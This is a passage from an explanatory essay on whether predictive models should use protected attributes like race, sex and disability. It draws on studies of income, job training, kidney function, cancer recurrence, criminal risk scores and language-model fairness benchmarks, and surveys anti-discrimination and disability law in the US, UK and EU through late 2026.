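The effect also varies with how far students expected to go in school. It was 0.33 standard deviations for those who expected to stop after high school and 0.57 for those who expected to get a doctorate or professional degree, so a model that subtracts the same amount for every diagnosis would be wrong about many students with ADHD. The effect also depends on the outcome the school wants to predict. When Ai looked at how strongly students identified with science, the total gap was only 0.07, with almost no direct effect of ADHD, so the diagnosis would add little to a model predicting that outcome.

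### Income and job training

The strongest evidence for unawareness comes from Höltgen and Oliver, who show that a model given the protected attribute can exaggerate the difference between groups that it is supposed to capture.

This happens because logistic regression adds a fixed amount to the sum z for every member of a group, then converts z into a probability, and the same change in z moves the probability more near 0.50 than near 0 or 1. Suppose a man with certain features has a predicted probability of 0.95, and a woman with the same features has 0.90. Their values of z are about 2.94 and 2.20, so being a man adds about 0.75. If another woman's prediction is exactly 0.50, her z is 0. A man with her features has a z of 0.75, which converts to a probability of 0.68. The gap is therefore 5 points among the safest cases but 18 points at the cut-off, where it changes decisions. If the real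 difference between men and women is smaller there, the model overestimates it.

Höltgen and Oliver found this in census data from New York. They used two models to predict whether people earned at least $50,000, one based on education and sex and the other on education alone.

| | Men predicted to earn $50,000 | Women predicted to earn $50,000 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aware model | 47.7% | 21.2% | 70.0% |
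| Blind model | 38.9% | 44.9% | 69.9% |

Under the aware model, men needed a two-year associate's degree and women needed a master's degree. At the cut-off, it overestimated men's chances and underestimated women's. At its own cut-off, the blind model was about right for men and slightly overestimated women's chances. The two models were about equally accurate, so comparing accuracy alone would miss these differences.

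Two models can disagree about many people and still be equally accurate if those people's chances are close to 50%. If someone has a 48% chance of earning that much, predicting "no" is right 52% of the time and predicting "yes" is right 48% of the time, so switching the prediction lowers accuracy for that person by only 4 points. Höltgen and Oliver prove that the more people have chances close to 50%, the more two models of similar accuracy can differ.

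They then ran larger tests on American census data about income and employment, with 1.4 to 3.2 million people in each comparison, and on records of 69,372 unemployed people in Switzerland. They used logistic regression and boosted decision trees, a more flexible method that adds up the results of many small sets of yes-or-no questions. The attributes tested were sex or gender, race, and citizenship. Leaving the attribute out never reduced accuracy by as much as 1%, and sometimes raised it. The gap between the groups' rates of favourable predictions shrank by between 15% and 80%, and by around 20% for race in the census data.

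Höltgen and Oliver's practical case is a system that Austria's public employment service planned to use to sort unemployed people into three groups by their chances of finding work. It would offer expensive training only to the middle group. The published version of the model lowered the score of every woman, then lowered it again for women who cared for relatives or children. Men's scores had no such deduction. The model put 5% of women and 3% of men in the bottom group, which would get no training. Defenders replied that the model reflected people's real chances on the labour market. After a long legal and political dispute, the system was still not in use when Höltgen and Oliver wrote their paper.

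The researchers didn't have the Austrian data, so they recreated the situation with the Swiss records. A person went into the bottom group if the model estimated less than a 25% chance that they would be employed for at least six of the next 24 months. The last column below is the chance that the model ranks a random person who met that employment target above a random person who did not.

| Model | Men in the bottom group | Women in the bottom group | Ranking accuracy |
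|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, aware | 1.6% | 2.2% | 0.680 |
| Logistic regression, blind | 1.7% | 2.0% | 0.680 |
| Decision trees, aware | 3.9% | 8.3% | 0.700 |
| Decision trees, blind | 4.5% | 6.1% | 0.697 |

With the tree-based models, leaving out protected attributes cut the gap from 4.4 points to 1.6. More women and slightly fewer men would get access to training. With logistic regression, the type of model Austria published, the gap was small to begin with, so the evidence for leaving the attributes out comes mostly from the tree-based models.

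It also depends on the odd Austrian rule that the people with the worst chances get nothing. If the service gave training to the bottom group instead, the aware trees would offer it to 8.3% of women and the blind trees to only 6.1%, so the blind trees would reduce the help women get. Höltgen and Oliver recommend testing both models where possible, and mention health care as an area where leaving an attribute out may do more harm than good.

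### Kidney function and cancer recurrence

Medicine has examples of both fair and harmful omissions. Doctors usually estimate kidney function from age, sex and the blood level of creatinine, a waste product. A widely used American equation from 2009 also multiplied the result by 1.159 for Black patients, because Black participants in the underlying studies had higher creatinine at the same measured kidney function.

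In the United States, patients who are not yet on dialysis can start to build up waiting time for a kidney transplant once their estimated kidney function falls to 20. A white patient with an estimate of 18 qualified, but a Black patient with the same blood test result had an estimate of 20.9 and did not.

In 2021 a task force of two American kidney organisations recommended a new equation without race. Inker and colleagues (2021), in *New Creatinine- and Cystatin C–Based Equations to Estimate GFR without Race*, compared the options with direct measurements of kidney function. These were the typical errors:

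| Equation | Black patients | Other patients |
|---|---|---|
| Old equation with race | 3.7 too high | 0.5 too high |
| Old equation with the race term deleted | 7.1 too low | 0.5 too high |
| New equation fitted without race | 3.6 too low | 3.9 too high |

The bottom row matches what the averaging formula predicts for blind models, with estimates too low for one group and too high for the other. For Black patients, the typical error is about as large as before but in the opposite direction, and for other patients it grew. The change looks worse on accuracy alone, but the direction of the error also matters, because an estimate that is too low gets a patient onto the waiting list sooner and one that is too high keeps the patient off it.

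Starting in January 2023, the national transplant network required hospitals to restore the waiting time that Black candidates had lost under the old equation. The Associated Press reported in 2024 that more than 14,000 of them had gained an average of about two years. Other candidates moved down the list because they compete for the same kidneys. Lower estimates of kidney function can also disadvantage Black patients, such as those who want to donate a kidney or need a drug that doctors avoid when the kidneys are weak. A better solution is to measure more. When Inker and colleagues added a second blood substance, cystatin C, the equation without race became more accurate and the difference between the groups shrank.

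*Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence When Race and Ethnicity Are Omitted as Predictors* (Khor et al., 2023) describes a case where leaving out race did harm. The study used the records of 4,230 patients in Southern California to predict whether bowel cancer would return after treatment. The model without race and ethnicity missed 12.0% of recurrences among Hispanic patients and 3.1% among white patients. Including race and ethnicity brought both figures to between 7% and 10%, which was an improvement for Hispanic patients but worse for white patients. These figures are uncertain, since the 12.0% could plausibly be anything from 6% to 19%, but the model without race and ethnicity was also less well calibrated for minority patients.

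Using race can improve a clinical algorithm partly because medical records are better for some groups than others. Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024), in *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities in data quality*, found that a recorded family history of cancer was less informative for Black patients than for white patients. A model that uses race can adjust for this difference, just as a college that knows an applicant has dyslexia can take it into account when considering a timed test score.

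Still, Coots and colleagues (2023) found in *Reevaluating the Role of Race and Ethnicity in Diabetes Screening* that including race and ethnicity made predictions of diabetes considerably more accurate but benefited patients only modestly. Most people got the same recommendation either way, and those whose recommendation changed had little to gain or lose from the change.

Suppose screening is worthwhile when a patient's risk is above 2%. A blind model estimates the risk for a certain kind of patient at 1.8%, while an aware model correctly estimates it at 2.3%. Screening 1,000 of these patients finds 23 cases, when 20 would have been just enough to justify the effort, so the aware model gives a net gain worth 3 cases per 1,000 people. The gain is small because when the two estimates are this close, everyone whose recommendation changes must also be close to the cut-off. In the reading-support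 example, where the estimates were 15% and 60%, the net gain was 30 per 100.

### Risk scores for women who are arrested

Courts in the United States use scores that predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. Women reoffend less often than men with similar records, so a score that leaves out sex tends to be too high for women and too low for men.

COMPAS, a commercial score from 1 to 10, left out gender and overestimated women's risk of reoffending in Broward County, Florida. According to *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, women with a score of 7 reoffended less than half the time, compared with more than 60% for men with the same score. Women who scored 7 were about as likely to reoffend as men who scored 5. In *Gender, Risk Assessment, and Sanctioning*, Skeem, Monahan and Lowenkamp (2016) found the same kind of overestimate in a tool for people convicted of federal crimes.

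If a judge detains everyone above a fixed score, he will jail some women under the blind score whom he would release under an accurate one. Adding sex to the score, or using separate scales for men and women, would correct this but raise men's scores. Police may be quicker to arrest a man than a woman for the same conduct, which could explain some of the difference between the sexes. But it would have to explain nearly all of the difference to justify the blind score.

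### Language models that treat everyone alike

The developer of a language model such as the one behind ChatGPT can't remove sex or religion by deleting a column of data, because users mention these things in their questions. Blindness here means giving the same answer whichever group the question is about.

For *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) wrote 16,000 multiple-choice questions on eight topics to test for this. In half of them the right answer distinguishes between two groups, and in the other half it treats them alike. In one question, a clothing shop forbids its staff to wear anything on their heads, and the model has to say which the shop could refuse to let an applicant wear, a baseball cap or a hijab. The right answer is the cap, because American employers have to make reasonable allowance for religion. Other questions depend on values. In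 one, two people visit a lawyer, one of them in a wheelchair, and the model has to say which of them it would be more harmful to assume had not understood the discussion.

The researchers used two measures. *Difference awareness* is the share of questions calling for a distinction in which the model picks the right group. *Contextual awareness* shows whether it makes distinctions only where it should:

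correct distinctions / (correct distinctions + distinctions where equal treatment was right).

Guessing at random gives one third on both.

Wang and colleagues tested ten models in late 2024. GPT-4o and Gemma-2 9b looked almost perfectly fair on established tests, scoring at least 0.95, but rarely scored above 0.75 on the new ones. Older tests were unlikely to reveal the problem because a model can pass 32 of the 37 that the researchers reviewed by never distinguishing between groups. More capable models had better contextual awareness but no better difference awareness. Telling a model to be unbiased usually made its difference awareness worse. For example, a model might correctly say that women were overrepresented in an occupation, then, after a reminder to be fair, say that neither sex was.

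In *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) repeated the value-based half of the test with ten models, some of them newer. They think models can recognise relevant differences but fall back on equal treatment because it is easier. So they asked each model to decide whether group membership mattered before answering. The table shows the difference-awareness scores of one of the newer models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. The middle column is an average over three follow-up prompts, two asking for an unbiased answer and one just repeating the question.

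| Topic | Direct answer | After a follow-up prompt | Two-step method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful assumptions | 17% | 1% | 42% |
| Offensive statements | 27% | 12% | 44% |
| Affirmative action in occupations | 77% | 25% | 90% |
| Cultural appropriation | 40% | 12% | 56% |

The two-step method looks less successful once we include the questions where equal treatment was right. On affirmative action, the model's accuracy over all the questions fell from 60% to 52%. It classified group membership as relevant in 97% of cases, when the correct figure was half. We can calculate from these scores that it got only about 14% of the equal-treatment questions right, down from 44%. Overall accuracy also fell on cultural appropriation, from 68% to about 61%, but rose on the other two topics.

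Zhang and colleagues then gave the model the correct answer to the first step, and its accuracy on affirmative action jumped to 86%. So on this topic, the model could act on a difference once it was told that the difference mattered. It was bad at identifying when a difference mattered, and a general instruction to pay more attention to groups does not help it do so. Wang and colleagues had found the same trade-off with their prompts.

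The "right" answers on these topics are open to dispute. For example, the scoring is based on the assumption that there should be extra efforts to recruit Black Americans into occupations where they are underrepresented, so someone who opposes affirmative action would mark those questions differently. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that users may prefer other values. Their test also leaves out medical reasons for treating groups differently, and much of it is specific to the United States.

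### Why blindness helped some people and hurt others

The results don't support a general rule for each attribute, such as ignoring race but not disability. Ignoring race helped Black kidney patients but harmed Hispanic cancer patients, and ignoring sex helped unemployed women but harms women in court.

As in the dyslexia examples, who gains depends on the direction of the error and on what the decision-maker does with the estimate.

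| Prediction | What blindness does to the estimate | What the estimate leads to | Who gains from blindness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney function | Lowers it for Black patients | A low estimate starts the waiting time for a transplant | Black patients |
| Finding work (Austrian rule) | Raises it for women | A low estimate rules out training | Women |
| Return of cancer | Lowers it for some Hispanic patients whose cancer returns | A high estimate can lead to closer monitoring | White patients |
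| Reoffending | Raises it for women | A high estimate can lead to detention | Men |

This shows who gains, but to judge whether they should, we also need to know why the groups differ in the data. If the attribute predicts lower grades because teachers mark some students down, a more accurate model only passes on the teachers' bias. The old kidney equation had a different fault. Its adjustment for race was too large, which made Black patients' estimates too high. But women's lower rate of reoffending seems to be mostly real, as does the higher risk of the Hispanic patients whose cancer the blind model missed. In these cases, the aware model would correct the blind model's mistakes.

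The size of the effect depends mainly on what other information the model has. The dropout model had 54 other features and lost nothing by ignoring four attributes, but a school that ignores dyslexia and has only marks to use could lose a great deal. None of these studies tested that case directly. A school with a few years of records could test it by training one model with dyslexia included and one without, then counting the pupils who would gain or lose a place.

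## When the law requires blindness and when it requires attention to disability

A school that compares a blind model with an aware one can keep the better one only if both are legal. Legislators have often banned the aware model for race and sex, but they have often made it unlawful to ignore disability.

### Corrections that the law forbids

In the 1980s, American state employment offices ranked job seekers on an aptitude test by comparing them only with others of their own racial group. Congress ended this practice in the Civil Rights Act of 1991. Employers may not adjust test scores, use different cut-offs or otherwise alter test results on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin, but this ban does not cover disability.

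The ban applies even if the adjustment would make the scores more accurate, so the employer in the "Jobs" case, who adjusts minority applicants' scores upwards, would be breaking American law. So would an employer who used Lipton and colleagues' separate cut-offs for men and women on a hiring test.

Throwing out a test's results can also be illegal. New Haven discarded the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because white candidates had done much better than Black candidates, and in 2009 the Supreme Court ruled that this discriminated against those who had passed. An employer worried about a test therefore has to improve it before anyone takes it.

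British law is similar. Binns and Kirkham (2021) explain in *How Could Equality and Data Protection Law Shape AI Fairness* that treating someone less favourably because of race or sex is direct discrimination, which good intentions don't excuse and which an organisation normally can't justify.

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 prohibits American lenders from counting race or sex against an applicant. Under Regulation B, which implements the Act, mortgage lenders must record applicants' race and sex so that regulators can check for discrimination, but most other lenders, such as credit card companies, may not ask.

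Age gets different treatment. A credit-scoring model may use it, provided that it doesn't count against applicants who are 62 or older.

A 2004 EU directive barred insurers from charging men and women different prices, but let countries exempt cases where reliable statistics showed that sex affected the risk. The Belgian consumer group Test-Achats challenged the exemption, and in March 2011 the EU's Court of Justice struck it down because it had no time limit. Since 21 December 2012, insurers have had to charge men and women the same for new policies.

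Suppose women's car accidents cost an insurer an average of €400 a year and men's cost €600. If the insurer covers equal numbers of each and ignores sex, it has to charge everyone €500 to cover these costs, so women pay €100 more than before. The ruling helped women buying annuities, which pay a yearly income until death. Insurers had paid women less per year because women live longer on average.

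Insurers can still use features that correlate with sex if those features affect risk in their own right. The European Commission's guidelines give engine size as an example, even though men drive more powerful cars on average. The test for proxies described earlier makes the same distinction, based on whether a feature is still useful once the protected attribute is known.

The US Supreme Court reached a similar result in 1978. Los Angeles had made female employees pay about 15% more into their pensions than men because women live longer on average. The Court accepted the statistics but ruled against the city, because many women die earlier than the average man and the law protects individuals. This ruling is stricter than Eidelson's account of treating people as individuals, which never requires anyone to ignore true and relevant facts.

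### Correcting the timed test

The law is different for the college applicant with dyslexia who has an ability of 70 but scores 60, because American testing rules are meant to get this applicant a score of 70. The Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990 (ADA) requires employers to give tests in a way that measures the intended skill and not an applicant's impaired sensory, manual or speaking skills, unless the test is meant to measure those skills. Under official guidance, for example, an applicant with severe dyslexia should be able to take a written test orally. The rules for college entrance exams are similar and mention extra time.

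The general duty is to make a *reasonable accommodation*, a change that removes a barrier without undue hardship for the organisation. Britain's Equality Act 2010 has a similar duty to make *reasonable adjustments*, which Binns and Kirkham describe as a two-part test. The time limit must put the applicant at a substantial disadvantage compared with people who aren't disabled, and the organisation must then take reasonable steps to remove the disadvantage. A step can be reasonable even if it has only some prospect of working, and the organisation may choose which step to take.

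British employers must make reasonable adjustments only for people whose disability they know about or should know about. Providers of services and public functions must plan ahead for disabled people they have not yet met.

A British case from 2007 concerned a police officer with dyslexia who was taking a promotion exam. The lower tribunal had decided that he was not disabled because he read well enough compared with most people. The appeal tribunal disagreed, holding that his performance should be compared with how he would have performed without dyslexia, which is the same comparison that counterfactual fairness makes.

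Another British rule prohibits *discrimination arising from disability*. It applies when an organisation treats someone unfavourably because of something that results from their disability, such as the applicant's score of 60 here, unless the treatment is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. A college that knows about the dyslexia and rejects the applicant for that score would have to justify the rejection, which would be difficult if the course doesn't require fast reading. Binns and Kirkham note that the organisation must know, or have reason to know, about the disability, but need not realise that it caused the problem.

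Both rules applied to a selection test in *Government Legal Service v Brookes* (2017). The British government's legal service screened trainee lawyers with an online multiple-choice test. Terri Brookes, who has Asperger's syndrome, asked to give short written answers instead. The service refused, and she scored 12 out of 22, two below the pass mark. She won her claims, including those for failure to make adjustments and discrimination arising from disability, and the service lost its appeal.

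A college that scores applicants automatically could comply with these laws and still use a blind model, but it would have to change the process around the model. Applicants need a way to request extra time before the test, and the model should treat a score of 70 earned with extra time like any other 70. It can't use completion time as a feature, because it would then mark down the people who received extra time. Someone must also be able to retest an applicant or override the model if a problem emerges later.

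The duty to accommodate also affects the college's other prediction, that applicants with dyslexia have a 40% chance of passing the course. The ADA protects people who are qualified once they have reasonable accommodations, so the relevant figure is the pass rate with those accommodations. If recorded lectures and longer exams would raise the rate to 75%, these applicants meet the 70% cut-off. If they would raise it only to 50%, the college has a better case for turning applicants away, but it would still have to show that its cut-off is justified.

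In the reading support example, American law requires more than accommodation. The Individuals with Disabilities Education Act requires states to find and assess children with disabilities, including dyslexia, who may need special education. The Act does not regulate predictive models as such, but a school that relied only on the blind model would miss all 60 pupils with dyslexia who need help. American college students, by contrast, have to ask for accommodations themselves.

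### Reasons for the difference, and a hard case

The usual explanation is that disability often affects what people need or can do, while race and sex rarely do. Susan Archibald worked as a road sweeper for a Scottish council until complications after surgery left her barely able to walk. She applied for more than 100 office jobs at the council but had to compete for each one like everyone else, and was eventually dismissed. In 2004 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled that the council's duty could include moving her to an office job without a competitive interview. It said that disability law "does not regard the differences between disabled people and others as irrelevant".

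Another reason for a flat ban is that governments and employers have so often used race to exclude people that a rule allowing its use whenever it improves a prediction would invite abuse. The person who judges whether the prediction is better may be the one who wants to discriminate. A flat ban rules out some accurate predictions in order to prevent many bad ones.

The laws also differ in whom they protect. Both men and women can complain of sex discrimination, so helping one sex usually means treating the other less favourably. But a person without a disability can't sue under the ADA over extra time given to a disabled person, and British law also permits more favourable treatment of disabled people.

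Sex differences in medical risk are a hard case for the argument from relevance. Suppose that, among patients with otherwise identical records, men have a 12% ten-year risk of a heart attack and women have a 6% risk. Doctors offer preventive treatment when the risk is above 10%. With equal numbers of men and women, a model that ignores sex estimates 9% for everyone, so the men miss out on treatment that would benefit them.

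British law doesn't stop doctors from using the 12% and 6% estimates. Binns and Kirkham point out that different treatment is not automatically less favourable, and here each patient gets the care that suits their risk. But an insurer in the EU isn't allowed to use the same difference to charge men more for life insurance, although sex is just as relevant to the claims it expects to pay.

Relevance therefore doesn't explain the difference between the doctor and the insurer. The effect on the person explains it better. A patient usually wants the most accurate estimate, while an insurance customer wants the lowest price. Banning different prices for men and women spreads the cost of a risk that nobody chose, which is a matter of what Beigang calls allocative fairness.

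The EU rules still let insurers consider some medical differences between women and men. According to the Commission's guidelines, an insurer that asks about family history may take into account that breast cancer in the family indicates a different risk for a woman than for a man.

In insurance, attention to disability is also not always meant to help. British insurers may charge disabled customers more if the insurers act reasonably and rely on relevant and reliable information, and the ADA has a similar exemption. American health insurers, however, may not set individual premiums by sex or health, although both predict costs.

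The case for considering a disability is strongest when the disability makes evidence misleading or creates a need that the decision is supposed to meet. Relevance doesn't justify every use of disability, and distrust of decision-makers is a better reason for keeping race out of lending than for keeping sex out of medicine. American constitutional law roughly reflects these differences. Judges are most suspicious when the government classifies people by race, somewhat less when it classifies them by sex, and much less when it classifies them by disability. In 2016 the Supreme Court of Wisconsin allowed judges to consider COMPAS risk scores that took gender into account, because it found that this made the scores more accurate.

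### Who has to know about the disability

The duty to accommodate is harder to meet because organisations often don't know who is disabled. The British legal definition of disability covers about 18% of people of working age, with conditions as different as dyslexia, depression, cancer and a peanut allergy.

People have good reasons not to disclose a disability. Trewin cites a field experiment in which researchers sent employers job applications that were alike except that some cover letters mentioned a spinal cord injury or Asperger's syndrome. The applications that disclosed a condition received 26% fewer positive responses, although neither condition was likely to affect productivity in the job.

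The ADA protects applicants' privacy by barring employers from asking about disabilities before making a job offer. The British Equality Act also restricts health questions before an offer, but employers may ask whether someone needs adjustments for the selection process or can do an essential part of the job. They may also ask about disability to monitor diversity. An employer can therefore learn that an applicant needs extra time without passing this information to the people or software that choose whom to hire.

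For many years, American testing companies undermined this separation by marking the college entrance test scores of students who had extra time because of a disability, to show that the conditions had been unusual. This practice, called *flagging*, let colleges infer a disability that they weren't allowed to ask about.

Mark Breimhorst, who has no hands, took the entrance test for business schools with extra time and received a flagged score. He sued the Educational Testing Service, which agreed in 2001 to stop flagging scores on several of its tests. Flagging ended in 2003 on the two main college entrance tests, the SAT and the ACT. The organisation that runs the law school test continued flagging scores until a settlement in 2014.

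Defenders of flagging argued that a score earned with extra time might not mean the same thing as one earned in standard time. The law school organisation had found that extra-time scores predicted better first-year grades than the students went on to earn. If the students got too much time, the test gave them an unfair advantage. But the first-year exams may have accommodated them less well than the entrance test did, in which case the scores were right. An admissions officer can't learn from a flag which explanation is correct or how many points to subtract. Adjusting the amount of extra time would be a more precise correction, and it would not reveal anyone's disability.

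The end of flagging made extra time more attractive to people who don't need it. In the American admissions fraud that prosecutors exposed in 2019, the organiser told wealthy parents to have their children diagnosed with learning disabilities to get them extra time, which made cheating easier.

Voluntary disclosure helps only those who disclose. Suppose the college's timed test lowers the scores of 100 applicants with dyslexia by 10 points each, and 50 of them ask for extra time. Those 50 regain their 10 points and the other 50 don't, so the average loss is 5 points. If the college instead gives everyone more time, all 100 regain their 10 points, but applicants without dyslexia gain 3. Each applicant with dyslexia is then at a 3-point disadvantage, which is less than the 5-point average, and nobody has to disclose anything. However, the 50 who would have disclosed are worse off than with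 individual extra time, so the college should still allow requests for more.

Changing the test for everyone works best when the problem is an irrelevant feature. Binns and Kirkham cite lenders whose models treat correct capitalisation in a loan application as a sign of creditworthiness. This could lower the scores of people with dyslexia who are able to repay. A lender that removes the feature fixes the problem for all of them without having to know which applicants have dyslexia.

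It works less well when the disability itself affects the outcome, because deleting a feature won't show the school which pupils need reading support.

Using a disability as an input also raises a problem under European data protection law, which treats disability and other health data as sensitive. The rules are strictest when a computer alone makes an important decision. Binns and Kirkham consider an employer that uses software to score video interviews and wants to correct the scores of applicants with speech impairments. Equality law would allow this correction and, in their view, probably require it. But data protection law allows a fully automated decision to use the impairment only with the applicant's explicit consent or for a reason of substantial public interest.

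Consent is a doubtful ground, because applicants may not feel free to refuse a potential employer. British law recognises equality of opportunity as a public interest, but that ground does not cover decisions about a particular person. The employer could therefore break equality law if its system ignores disability, and data protection law if the system takes it into account. Britain loosened its rules on automated decisions in 2025, after Binns and Kirkham wrote, but kept strict limits on decisions that use sensitive data. The employer can avoid the strictest rules by having a person make the decision, or by offering a different kind of interview.

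Even clear rights may have little effect in practice. Disabled people in Britain usually have to bring a claim themselves, and someone who sues a service provider risks having to pay the provider's legal costs.

### The law in late 2026

The EU has made it easier to use sensitive data to check AI models for bias. Article 10(5) of its AI Act of 2024 allowed developers of "high-risk" systems, such as those used for hiring, credit and school admissions, to process sensitive data to detect and correct bias. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) replaced that paragraph with a new Article 4a, which also covers organisations that use high-risk systems, as well as developers and users of other AI systems. The change took effect on 27 July 2026, according to IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*.

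The article allows an organisation to process sensitive data only when this is necessary to detect and correct bias and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would be inadequate. The organisation must restrict access to the data, may not pass them on, and must delete them once it has corrected the bias, if not sooner. A European bank could use this article to check its approval rates by ethnicity. The article is a poor fit for a model that needs each new applicant's diagnosis, because it covers only bias detection and correction and requires the data to be deleted afterwards. Sex is not on the EU's list of sensitive data, so checking results by sex doesn't require this permission.

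The new article doesn't oblige the additional organisations it covers to look for bias. Developers of high-risk systems will have to, but the same amendment postponed the rules for those systems to 2027 and 2028, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains.

The United States has moved towards judging decisions by their inputs. In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop enforcing disparate-impact rules as far as possible, arguing that liability for unequal results "all but requires individuals and businesses to consider race". The Department of Justice (2025) then removed disparate impact from its rules for organisations it funds, effective 10 December 2025. That change covers race, colour and national origin.

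Credit rules followed in April 2026, when the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) removed the "effects test" from Regulation B and declared that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not cover disparate impact. Under the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*, lenders may also no longer use race, colour, national origin or sex to define who qualifies for special credit programmes, which aim to help disadvantaged borrowers. Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* gives 21 July as the effective date and notes that most of the roughly 64,500 public comments opposed the change.

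On the CFPB's reading, the bank in the two-part city may refuse everyone in the south because of their postcode, as long as it did not choose postcodes in order to discriminate. For race, the Act then requires little more than unawareness and no intent to discriminate. Mortgage applicants may still be able to challenge a refusal, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act does cover disparate impact.

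The CFPB's rule may not settle the law. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts group of community developers sued over it on 29 October (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). States can also set their own rules. New Jersey adopted a disparate-impact rule, and the Mortgage Bankers Association sued to block it, arguing that it pushes lenders towards race-conscious choices (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*).

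That argument is strongest against a lender who would set different cut-offs by race to even out its approval rates. It is weaker against a lender who compares several race-blind models and, among those that predict equally well, picks the one with the smallest racial gap in approval rates. This lender considers race when designing the model, but two applicants with the same features still get the same decision. The main dispute is whether the law should treat choosing a model this way as racial discrimination.

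Employment law is changing more slowly because Congress wrote disparate impact into the Civil Rights Act of 1991. In June 2026, the Justice Department concluded that the disparate-impact guidelines of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) were unconstitutional. National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) notes that this opinion does not amend the law or end private or state-law claims. The EEOC planned to withdraw the guidelines effective January 2027.

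In July, the EEOC (2026) also proposed to stop requiring the reports in which large employers count their workers by race and sex. Without those reports, the agency would lose a way to notice unequal results.

None of these changes removes the duty to accommodate disability. The ADA defines discrimination to include failing to accommodate disabled people and using tests that screen them out without a good reason. Because these provisions are in the statute, an agency can enforce them less vigorously, but only Congress can repeal them. An American college may therefore have to ignore an applicant's race while giving the same applicant extra time for dyslexia.
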